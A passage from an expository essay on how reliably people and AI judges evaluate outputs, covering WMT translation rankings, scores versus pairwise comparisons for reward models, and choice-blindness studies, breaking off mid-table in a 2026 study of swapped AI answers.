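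The fall in agreement from 2010 to 2011 may not be real. In 2010 the organisers included the reference among the translations to be ranked, and it won or tied 96% of its comparisons, so raters could easily agree on those. The organisers also assumed that chance alone would produce a tie a third of the time, although only about 17% of comparisons were ties. In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) removed the reference and used the observed share of ties. This lowered kappa over all the 2010 data from 0.49 to 0.40, the same as the 2011 average.

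### Long sentences and contradictory results

Bojar and colleagues also found that agreement fell sharply as sentences got longer. Without the reference, kappa was above 0.4 only for sentences of up to about ten words, while half the sentences had 20 words or more. They recommended showing fewer translations at once, at least for long sentences, or splitting the sentences into shorter parts. Chatbot answers are usually much longer than 20 words, so the problem could be worse for rankings of AI outputs.

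Some disagreement came from the task itself. In one English sentence, the company FCC had awarded a tunnel contract, but in the Czech reference, FCC had received it. Two systems translated the English correctly. Three of the six people who judged these translations relied on the original and marked both as fine, while the other three relied on the reference and marked both as wrong.

The way organisers combined the rankings also affected who won. In the 2010 English-to-Czech evaluation, CU-Bojar won or tied 65.6% of its comparisons, while PC-Trans, a commercial system, won or tied 62.1%. Counting only outright wins put PC-Trans ahead, 49.4% to 45.0%.

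In *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, Lopez (2012) checked whether the results of 25 evaluations from 2010 and 2011 fitted any single order of the systems. In 16 of them no order fitted, because the results contained cycles in which system A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. One person's ranking of five translations cannot contain a cycle, but cycles can appear when organisers combine rankings by different people of different sentences, even if every rater is consistent. For French to English in 2010, the best possible order still contradicted 61 judgements, and the official order contradicted 107. In one 2011 evaluation a consistent order existed, but the system that had beaten every other one came third in the official scores.

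### Five-way rankings against plain pairs

Given these problems, raters might have done better with two translations at a time. Bojar and colleagues tried this on a small scale with CU-Bojar and another Czech system, CU-TectoMT. The two systems had appeared together in 81 five-way rankings, which covered 63 different sentences. CU-TectoMT ranked higher in 37, CU-Bojar ranked higher in 29, and they tied in 15. Six people, including each system's main author, then compared only the two systems' translations of each sentence, without knowing which system had produced which. They could choose either translation or mark both as fine or both as wrong.

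The plain comparisons did not settle which system was better. The six people preferred CU-Bojar 125 times and CU-TectoMT 118 times, and all six gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences. Kappa averaged 0.41 over pairs of raters, slightly below the 0.44 for that year's five-way rankings without the reference, across all languages. Much of the disagreement was over how good a translation had to be to count as fine. One person marked both translations as wrong for 36 of the 63 sentences, while two others did so for only nine. But treating "both fine" and "both wrong" as the same answer did not raise agreement.

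This is the closest WMT came to testing whether five-way ranking makes judgements less reliable, and judgements of pairs were no more reliable. But the test somewhat favoured five-way ranking, because the two systems compared in pairs were close in quality, while the five-way rankings included easy comparisons between good and bad systems.

The rankings' validity was also doubtful. In a separate evaluation, people read short machine-translated texts and answered three yes-or-no questions about each. CU-TectoMT came first, although it had been fourth in the WMT ranking. When Bojar and colleagues had a small group rank translations of the same texts, CU-TectoMT was again among the lowest. Raters apparently penalised faults that did not stop readers from understanding the text.

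### The same format with different raters

The 2013 evaluation is a better test of how much the choice of judges matters. The organisers collected about 280,000 pairwise results from researchers and 664,000 from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Workers earned $0.25 for three five-way rankings. To screen them, the organisers hid among the tasks some comparisons on which researchers strongly agreed, and rejected workers who failed more than half of these. Even after this screening, the workers' kappa was 0.25, compared with 0.40 for researchers using the same format. That gap is more than twice the 2007 gap between ranking sentences directly and deriving rankings from adequacy scores.

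Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2013), in *Findings of the 2013 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, tested stricter screening of crowd workers on Russian-to-English translations. Raising the pass mark from 50% to 80% of the hidden comparisons increased the workers' kappa from 0.23 to 0.40, but left only 1,851 of 16,605 results. At 90%, kappa fell to 0.34 and 849 results remained. Some crowd workers were evidently careful enough to match researchers. The organisers could not tell whether the others were rushing or had different ideas about what mattered in a translation.

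Training in translation may raise agreement a little further. Vela and van Genabith (2015), in *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees*, had translation students rank English-to-German output in the same way. They report a kappa of 0.51 between students and 0.77 between the same student's repeated rankings, compared with 0.46 and 0.65 for the WMT researchers. The students also used fewer ties, though many complained that translations of similar quality were hard to order.

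The students' advantage is probably smaller than these figures suggest. With three possible outcomes, Vela and van Genabith's formula for chance agreement cannot give a value below one third, but their pilot study lists values as low as 0.095. If chance agreement is set at one third for every student, self-consistency in the pilot falls from 0.75 to 0.70, and any higher value would lower it further. The two groups ranked the same system first and agreed closely on the weakest ones, so Vela and van Genabith concluded that ranking needs good knowledge of both languages but no training as a translator.

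### Scoring one translation at a time

In 2016 WMT tried direct assessment alongside the rankings, and it became the standard in 2017. Raters see one translation and a reference in the same language, and use a slider to score from 0 to 100 how well the translation expresses the reference's meaning. They do not need to know the original language, so organisers can recruit from a much larger pool.

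The task around the slider was far more structured than the scoring that had failed in 2007. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) had tested ways of screening crowd workers without comparing them to experts. In the WMT version, each batch of 100 translations included copies of some of them that software had damaged by replacing a run of words with a random phrase. A statistical test checked whether the worker had scored the damaged copies lower than the originals. Of the 1,307 people who scored adequacy in 2016, only 735 passed. When those 735 judged exact repeats, 98% showed no significant difference between their first and second scores.

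The organisers also allowed for strict and lenient raters. They subtracted each rater's average from each of that rater's scores and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary:

standardised score = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

If one rater's scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and another's average 40 with a standard deviation of 20, an 80 from the first and a 60 from the second both standardise to 1. A system's result is the average of its standardised scores.

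The method assumes that raters see translations of similar quality overall. A rater who gets mostly excellent translations will have a high average, so a translation that is only good will score below zero. Scoring translations separately was partly meant to keep a system's result from depending on the other translations a rater saw. Between 2018 and 2020, the organisers started to give raters sentences from whole documents, and a system's result again depended partly on the other translations in the batch.

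In 2016, systems' results from direct assessment and from researchers' rankings had correlations of between 0.92 and 0.997 across seven language directions, where 1 is a perfect linear match. Screened crowd workers could therefore largely reproduce the researchers' results. The organisers also no longer had to leave out sentences of more than 30 words. But they could not calculate kappa in the usual way for a 100-point scale, so these results do not show that individual judgements became more reliable. Averages can be precise even when single scores are not. For example, if a system's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 500 independent scores has a standard error of only about 1.1.

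Graham (2016), in *Direct Assessment*, estimated that direct scoring would take about half as long as ranking, or less. Ranking required 100 batches per system at about five minutes each, or roughly eight hours, compared with two and a half hours for 500 direct scores. The time saving came mainly from a smaller sample, because raters spent about 20 seconds on each translation in a 15-translation ranking batch and 18 seconds on each direct score. Screening removed about half of the adequacy scores in 2016. At that rate, 500 usable scores would take about five hours.

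### Marking errors

Averaging scores removes random mistakes but not mistakes that most raters share. This mattered in 2018, when two evaluations that used direct scores from non-experts reported that systems translated news as well as people or better. If raters who aren't trained translators miss subtle errors, collecting more of their scores will not reveal a difference between a fluent machine translation and an accurate human one.

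*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) instead had professional translators mark errors using a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a system for classifying translation errors. The translators read each text within its whole document, highlighted every error they found, and chose its type, such as mistranslation or grammar, and its severity. A major error usually adds 5 points to the translation's score, a minor one 1 point and a minor punctuation error 0.1, so lower scores are better. A German translation that turns a bank that lends money into a riverbank and also misplaces a comma would score 5.1.

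Under this method, the overall score is calculated from the errors translators mark, so two people who find the same errors and classify them the same way will always produce the same total. They can still disagree about whether a phrase is wrong or how serious an error is, and calling an error major instead of minor adds 4 points. Raters give more detail than in a ranking, but each decision is narrower, as it was when raters in 2007 ranked phrases instead of sentences.

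The study covered leading systems from the 2020 evaluation in two directions, English to German and Chinese to English. The ranking based on the translators' error marks differed substantially from WMT's, and human translations scored clearly better than machine ones. Some automatic measures matched the translators' results more closely than WMT's human scores did.

WMT and the new study differed in both format and raters, so the changed order of the systems does not by itself show which difference mattered. Freitag and colleagues therefore also collected simple scores from 0 to 6, some from professional translators and some from crowd workers. The professionals' scores were closer to the error-based results, which suggests that much of the improvement came from hiring better raters. The comparison favours professionals somewhat, because the standard was error marks made by other professionals.

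Full error marking is slow and needs trained specialists. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler method in *Error Span Annotation*. Raters highlight errors and mark them as major or minor, without classifying them by type, and then score the whole translation from 0 to 100. In a test comparing 12 English-to-German systems and a human translation, the method was faster and cheaper than MQM and gave results of similar quality without MQM specialists. Raters must look for specific errors before choosing a score, which neither the 2007 scales nor direct assessment required. Developers can also use the highlighted errors to train models.

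Software can do part of the search for errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan had an automatic system highlight likely errors, which raters could then correct. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, and the results were of similar quality. Raters might accept the software's suggestions too readily, though Zouhar and colleagues found little sign of this.

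WMT adopted error-span annotation for its main evaluation in 2024. In 2025 the organisers used it for most of the language pairs that people judged and kept full MQM for two. They hired professional raters for both methods, even though the lighter error-span method does not require MQM specialists.

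## Scoring answers and comparing them: when the same raters contradict themselves

The translation evaluations switched from scores to rankings and later back to scores. If scores and rankings record the same opinion, the answer with the higher score should also win when a rater compares two answers directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on answers to ordinary requests and found that the two formats gave the same result less than half the time.

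### The same answers in two formats

The test used 500 pairs of answers by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen workers on Mechanical Turk scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or marked them equal. Both groups had the same instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Four people judged each item, and the researchers pooled three of the four judgements. The researchers also had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, do both tasks for about 42,000 pairs.

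Bansal and colleagues then turned the scores into preferences, counting equal scores as a tie. The formats matched only if both gave the same result: first answer, second answer or tie. On this measure they disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58.0% for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction gives these two figures the other way round.)

| Result | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
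| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only one format gives a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement therefore involved a tie in one format, and reversals were much rarer. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5, which is still weak agreement. Given how often each format produced ties and wins, people's results would have matched on about 33% of pairs by chance, so the observed 40.6% gives a kappa of only 0.11.

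Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so only GPT-3.5 can be said to have contradicted itself. Some of the human inconsistency must be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparisons against the pooled choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit if only one side marked a tie. Agreement between the two formats, counted the same way, was about 63%, so switching format produced about as much disagreement as switching rater. The format may still have had some effect, because pooled judgements should be steadier than one person's.

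### Ties and close pairs

Scores produced more ties than comparisons did (40.8% against 30.9% for people). About 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left only three possible scores for them, so many pairs tied. A rater who gives two answers a 6 may still prefer one of them, as raters for the HelpSteer2 dataset did with some equally scored answers. GPT-3.5 had an additional source of ties, because the researchers showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed.

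Inconsistent pairs were also closer in quality. When people scored the two answers differently, the average gap was 1.58 points if the comparison favoured the higher-scored answer and 1.28 if it favoured the lower-scored one. Comparisons of inconsistent pairs were also more evenly split. A small error in either format can reverse the result for a close pair, but usually not for a pair with a large difference in quality.

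Raters may also look for different things in each format. Bansal and colleagues asked people to explain their judgements of 50 pairs of answers. In one pair, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, a longer story that one of them described as a riddle. But people who scored the answers separately gave the second 2, 1 and 2 because it broke the rules, and gave the first 4, 4 and 5. Raters seem to have checked the answer against the instructions when scoring, and looked for differences between the answers when comparing. This is only one example, and the explanations may not reflect how the raters decided, since people in choice blindness experiments defend options they had rejected.

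In a further test, raters scored both answers side by side from 1 to 7. On 58% of 500 pairs, these scores implied a different preference from the scores given separately. The scale was the same, so the cause must be either the presence of the other answer or noise that would appear in any second round of judging. Having new raters score the answers separately again would help to distinguish between these causes.

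Later AI raters also contradict themselves. GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50% of pairs in the same study, and *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that answers with lower scores sometimes win direct comparisons. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) finds that Llama 70B, scoring on a five-point scale, gave the preferred answer a higher score only 50.1% of the time, counting ties as failures. But contradictions over close pairs don't necessarily make an overall ranking less accurate. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), a small model's preferences contained far more cycles than a stronger model's, yet its rankings did not match human rankings significantly worse.

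### Effects on trained models

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons to find out whether the format matters for training. Alpaca wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new requests, and each reward model picked the answer it rated highest. People then judged these answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in both formats. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, with ties counted as half a win.

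| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| Scores | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

A developer who evaluated by comparison would conclude that comparisons make much better training data, while one who evaluated by scores would see almost no difference. With 553 requests, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the 0.7-point gap in the second row could easily be chance.

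The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge. With a different type of reward model, training on scores led 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 scored the answers, and training on comparisons led 47.3% to 43.9% when it compared them. A similar reversal appeared when the researchers converted the scores into pairs and used the same loss for both models, so the training formula did not cause it. GPT-3.5 evidently judged answers differently in each format, and the reward models learned those differences, since random noise would not favour whichever model had trained on the evaluator's format.

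### Experts who used both formats

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of different raters by having the same specialists score and compare Chinese paintings. Fifteen specialists judged 150 paintings, with five specialists assigned to each of three categories. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs in each category and could declare ties.

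The researchers converted each expert's scores into preferences on the same 612 pairs. At least four of the five experts agreed on 65.6% of the direct comparisons but only 52.7% of the preferences derived from scores. All five agreed on 42.4% and 28.7% respectively. Multi-rater kappa was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.306 for scores.

Some of this gap comes from how experts used the scale. One expert's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Converting each expert's scores separately removes the difference in averages, but an expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s will still produce many ties. The task order may also have favoured comparisons, because the experts already knew the paintings by the time they compared them. Zhao and colleagues gave the experts reference paintings to consult while scoring, so unclear scale levels are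 a less likely explanation here than in the early translation evaluations.

Comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, against 7 for scores, because there were so many more of them. They also could not show how good a painting was in absolute terms. Ten poor paintings can be ranked as easily as ten masterpieces, and no comparison linked a landscape to a figure painting. Similarly, if every AI answer about the wine stain recommended a hot tumble dryer, raters could still choose the best one, and the developer would not learn that all of them were bad advice.

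Zhao and colleagues combined the formats by using comparisons for the order and scores for the scale. In each group they chose up to six paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on and used these as fixed points. They then estimated a value q for each painting from the comparisons and converted it with

score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(a × q + b)))

where a and b make the fixed points match their original scores as closely as possible. Two ways of estimating q then gave results that differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without the fixed points.

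### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

These results could still come from one stable preference that scores record less precisely than comparisons do. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that such a preference always exists. They note that psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose one option but put a higher number on the other. This could happen if people form their preferences as they answer.

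To see what unstable feedback on AI outputs looks like, the researchers examined 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which the same person had scored an identical exchange twice and given scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted the cases into four kinds.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | 25 | A correct explanation of geocaching rules scored 89 and 15 |
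| Constructed preference: it depends on what the rater has in mind | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement error: the rater misread or misunderstood | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

The shares describe only responses already known to be inconsistent. The researchers also relied on their own view of whether an exchange gave people anything to have a preference about when they sorted the responses. Someone who scores a correct explanation 89 and then 15 might have no preference, or might have been careless the second time. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks.

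They propose four tests for future datasets: repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, and ask several questions about the same value. They applied the rewording test to PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. For pairs of requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different words.

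The less consistent half of raters were also more lenient, giving harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Simple averaging would not correct this kind of bias. But a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain some of the link between inconsistency and leniency. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve reward models.

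Both datasets contain scores, so they cannot show how common non-attitudes are in direct comparisons. The painting experts made the same choice 78% to 93% of the time when they saw a pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters comparing chatbot answers made the same choice 68% of the time after three days. Neither result fits the idea that most choices are arbitrary, although the experts saw the pairs again after only a short gap and may have remembered their answers.

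### Noise or a different question

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven experiments on Mechanical Turk with 100 people in each. They randomly assigned people to give numerical answers or to compare items in pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons. Five of the experiments used questions with known correct answers, so any gap between the formats in those five had to come from error.

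| Task | Errors in direct comparisons | Errors in comparisons derived from numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |

If people compared two items by privately giving each a number and choosing the larger, their direct comparisons should be no more accurate than comparisons derived from their scores. Shah and colleagues conclude that people compare in some other way. Comparing was also faster in every task. But a number carries more information than a choice, so they worked out which format gives better final estimates. With both formats, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of judgements, and comparisons give the smaller error if their noise is low enough. They suggest trying both formats on a few items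 with known answers before choosing.

Scores and comparisons of AI answers may differ in what they measure as well as in how noisy they are. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a difference from how often people choose each answer, so it treats these improvements as equal. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses this to prove that no training method based only on choices can always find the model a developer would most prefer. Suppose model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one request and model B has slightly better style on two others. B wins two comparisons to one, and the data don't show that A's win matters more.

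Whitfill and Slocum propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They collected hypothetical amounts for 25,000 pairs, and raters said the task took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. The test favours the first model, which was trained on the quantity it had to predict, but it does show that the amounts were not just noise. The result doesn't contradict Xu and colleagues' proof that grades can make a ranking less accurate, because that proof concerns the order of items and Whitfill and Slocum address trade-offs between requests.

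### When graded answers reduce error

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give a more general argument for grades. They treat each label as an estimate Z of the share of people who would prefer the first answer: 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse", with further values in between. If d is the first answer's reward minus the second's, and σ(d) is the Bradley-Terry probability for that difference, the loss for one pair is

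loss = −Z log σ(d) − (1 − Z) log σ(−d)

This is the usual loss when the only labels are 0 and 1. The proof requires raters to be right on average, so that the mean label for a pair equals the true share of people who prefer the first answer. If that share is 80%, the labels on each scale below average 0.8, but they vary less as the scale gets finer.

| Available labels | Labels raters give | Variance |
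|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% give 1, 20% give 0 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 60% give 1, 40% give 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 20% give 1, 80% give 0.75 | 0.01 |

Liu and colleagues prove that under this condition, graded labels never raise the Rademacher complexity and can lower it. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a model can fit random noise, and a lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data.

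Real raters may not meet the condition. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the first answer and all call it "slightly better" (0.75), while the other 20% call it "slightly worse" (0.25). The average label is 0.65, so the reward model would learn that opinion is more divided than it is. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. Raters would then have to predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own.

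Their experiments do not test whether people can do this, because the labels came from a large reward model and were generated to satisfy the condition. On a separate benchmark, a small Llama model trained on these labels reached 76.7% accuracy with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The result shows what developers lose by discarding accurate grades. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four strengths of preference for Llama 3, but treated the top two as the same and dropped the rest. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* likewise used only "much better" judgements to test models, because people repeated their slight preferences too rarely.

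Developers can also estimate how divided people are without asking each rater for a grade. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had the language model Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times, as a stand-in for ten people. If k of the n simulated judgements favour the first answer, the margin is

m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

The margin m is 1 when the judgements are unanimous, 0.6 when they split 8 to 2, and 0 when they split evenly. The training loss becomes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), which trains the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the simulated raters agree.

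To test it, three people looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer, much as Liu and colleagues recommend. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626 for requests with several good answers, but barely changed for requests with one correct answer. Each of the six datasets had only 25 pairs, and the correlation fell in two of them. The formula also ignores which answer the simulated raters prefer. If all ten disagree with the human rater, the margin is still 1, and training pushes the reward model hardest towards the answer none of them chose.

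## Reasons for choices people did not make: stockings, faces and AI answers

Scores, rankings and comparisons record what a rater prefers. A written reason is meant to show what caused that preference. If raters write that an answer was too long, for example, the developer can train the model to write shorter ones. This works only if raters know what influenced them, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people do.

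### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe posing as consumer researchers and asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason. When asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer.

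The researchers were unsure why position mattered. People may have looked from left to right and put off choosing until they had seen everything. Someone comparing two AI answers could similarly favour the one on the right, and would probably cite its content as the reason.

People also gave credit to details that had made little difference. In another experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out hardly changed how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description thought it had increased the scene's impact.

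Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by observing how they decided. To them, this feels like introspection. Most people think a finer weave is a good reason to prefer a pair of stockings and a position on the table is not, so they mention the weave.

If people infer their reasons from common knowledge, outsiders with the same knowledge should arrive at the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each judgement. The researchers calculated the true effects by comparing readers who had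 seen a detail with readers who had not. Outsiders who had not read the application guessed each detail's effect. The table shows the correlations.

| Quality judged | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, where most people know that good academic results ought to count. But the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98, so even a correct reason may not come from introspection. The low correlations are very imprecise because each covers only five details. A correlation of 0.11, for example, is compatible with a true value from about −0.86 to 0.90. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that readers did have some access to their own thinking.

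Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other weaknesses. They deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would matter were no more accurate than people's reports. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In several of the studies, the influence a person named may have mattered more than the one the researchers varied.

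### When people can report what they were thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on what a researcher asks for. People who think aloud during a task can report what is in their short-term memory, the small amount of information they are attending to at that moment. If the researcher asks about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. Explanations given afterwards are riskier because the information may no longer be in memory, so people may have to infer those too.

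This account can also explain the stockings result, because shoppers had no reason to attend to position. But it suggests that such cases are less typical than Nisbett and Wilson believed. A rater who reads that a hot tumble dryer removes wine stains and thinks "that would set the stain" can report the thought accurately. But they could report having read the last answer less carefully than the first only if they had noticed it at the time.

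*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings study, argues that introspection concerns the decision process, not its causes, and that researchers have confused the two. On this view, people's failure to identify a cause of their choice does not show that introspection is untrustworthy. A developer still needs to know the causes, because a reward model will learn to score highly whatever raters' choices consistently favour, whether or not the raters were aware of it.

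### The weights people say they use

Researchers can check reasons more systematically by asking people how much each feature mattered and comparing this with weights estimated from their judgements. For choices between two options, a common formula is

log(P / (1 − P)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

P is the probability of choosing the first option, each d is the difference between the options on one feature, and each w is the weight of that feature. Suppose a rater compares many pairs of cleaning instructions that differ in their number of correct steps and their length. If the best-fitting weights are 1 for each extra correct step and −0.5 for each extra 100 words, one more correct step counts as much as 200 fewer words. The analyst can compare these weights with the rater's own account, which might be that length did not matter.

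In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed studies that made this kind of comparison, mostly with clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from test scores and stockbrokers assessing shares. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies between stated and estimated weights. Nearly all of them also found some match, which Nisbett and Wilson thought more striking. They attributed the match to training, because a clinician learns which test results indicate severe illness and could state suitable weights before seeing any patients. They therefore recommended that researchers also ask people for their weights in advance, or for the weights a typical colleague would use, to see whether people's reports of their own judgements were any more accurate than these.

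In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues found much better self-knowledge. People made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the film's plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The correlation between the weights a person reported and those estimated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without such people the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

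The researchers also showed each person's choices to observers and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. The people who had made the choices were more accurate than the observers, so common knowledge alone would not explain their accuracy. Morris and colleagues argue that older studies underestimated self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes. In their data, only 40% of people did, and the rest used shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute.

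The task made accurate reporting fairly easy, though. The researchers had divided each option into nine named attributes, and people used the same attributes 100 times. A rater comparing two essays has no such list and may be influenced by something nobody would think to include.

### Swapped photographs

Estimated weights describe a person's choices on average, so they cannot show that a particular reason is false. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that could. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

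After the researchers excluded two people who had seen how the trick worked, 354 swaps remained. People noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% including those they identified in an interview afterwards. Even with unlimited time to choose and faces that looked quite different, people noticed no more than 27% at the time. Of those who noticed none, 84% said in the interview that they would have spotted such a swap. The researchers call the failure to notice a swap *choice blindness*.

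When photographs were swapped, people's explanations were as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real choices. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had, which cannot have caused the choice, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman. Others must have been about the face originally chosen, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. Still others were too general to trace to either face.

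Since people explained the swapped photographs much as they explained their real choices, Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people often invent reasons for real choices too. The experiment cannot settle this, because only the people handed the wrong photograph were asked to explain a choice they hadn't made, and someone who trusts the experimenter will try to make sense of that. Participants were also not looking for tricks, and the researchers had no doubt that most would have spotted the swaps if asked to watch for them.

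Choice blindness extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before participants tried their choice again and explained it. Participants detected at most a third of the switches overall, and at most half when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) note that the effect persists when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

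People are more likely to notice a switch when it involves their own moral views. In a 2012 study, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a trick survey form to reverse some of the positions people had just taken on moral issues. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that people noticed between a third and a half of these reversals at the time, though some went on to defend the opposite of their original position.

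Careful questioning can change the result even more. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an expert guided people to describe how they had chosen. These people detected 80% of the swaps for those choices, compared with about 20%, by the researchers' count, under the original procedure. The researchers conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware with the right kind of attention. But describing a choice in detail may help people remember the face, so better detection does not prove that the descriptions were accurate. An expert interview after every comparison would also be far too slow for most AI training data.

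### Swapped AI answers

In March 2026, Wu applied the same method to AI feedback. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, and each answer was between 50 and 500 characters long. After ten of the 20 choices, Wu showed the rater a single answer on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to write down why. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer the rater had rejected.

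Raters pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters never did. When they missed a swap, the reasons they wrote were about as long as reasons for choices they had actually made, and took about as much time to write. Wu classified all 200 reasons by what they referred to.

| What the written reason referred to | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
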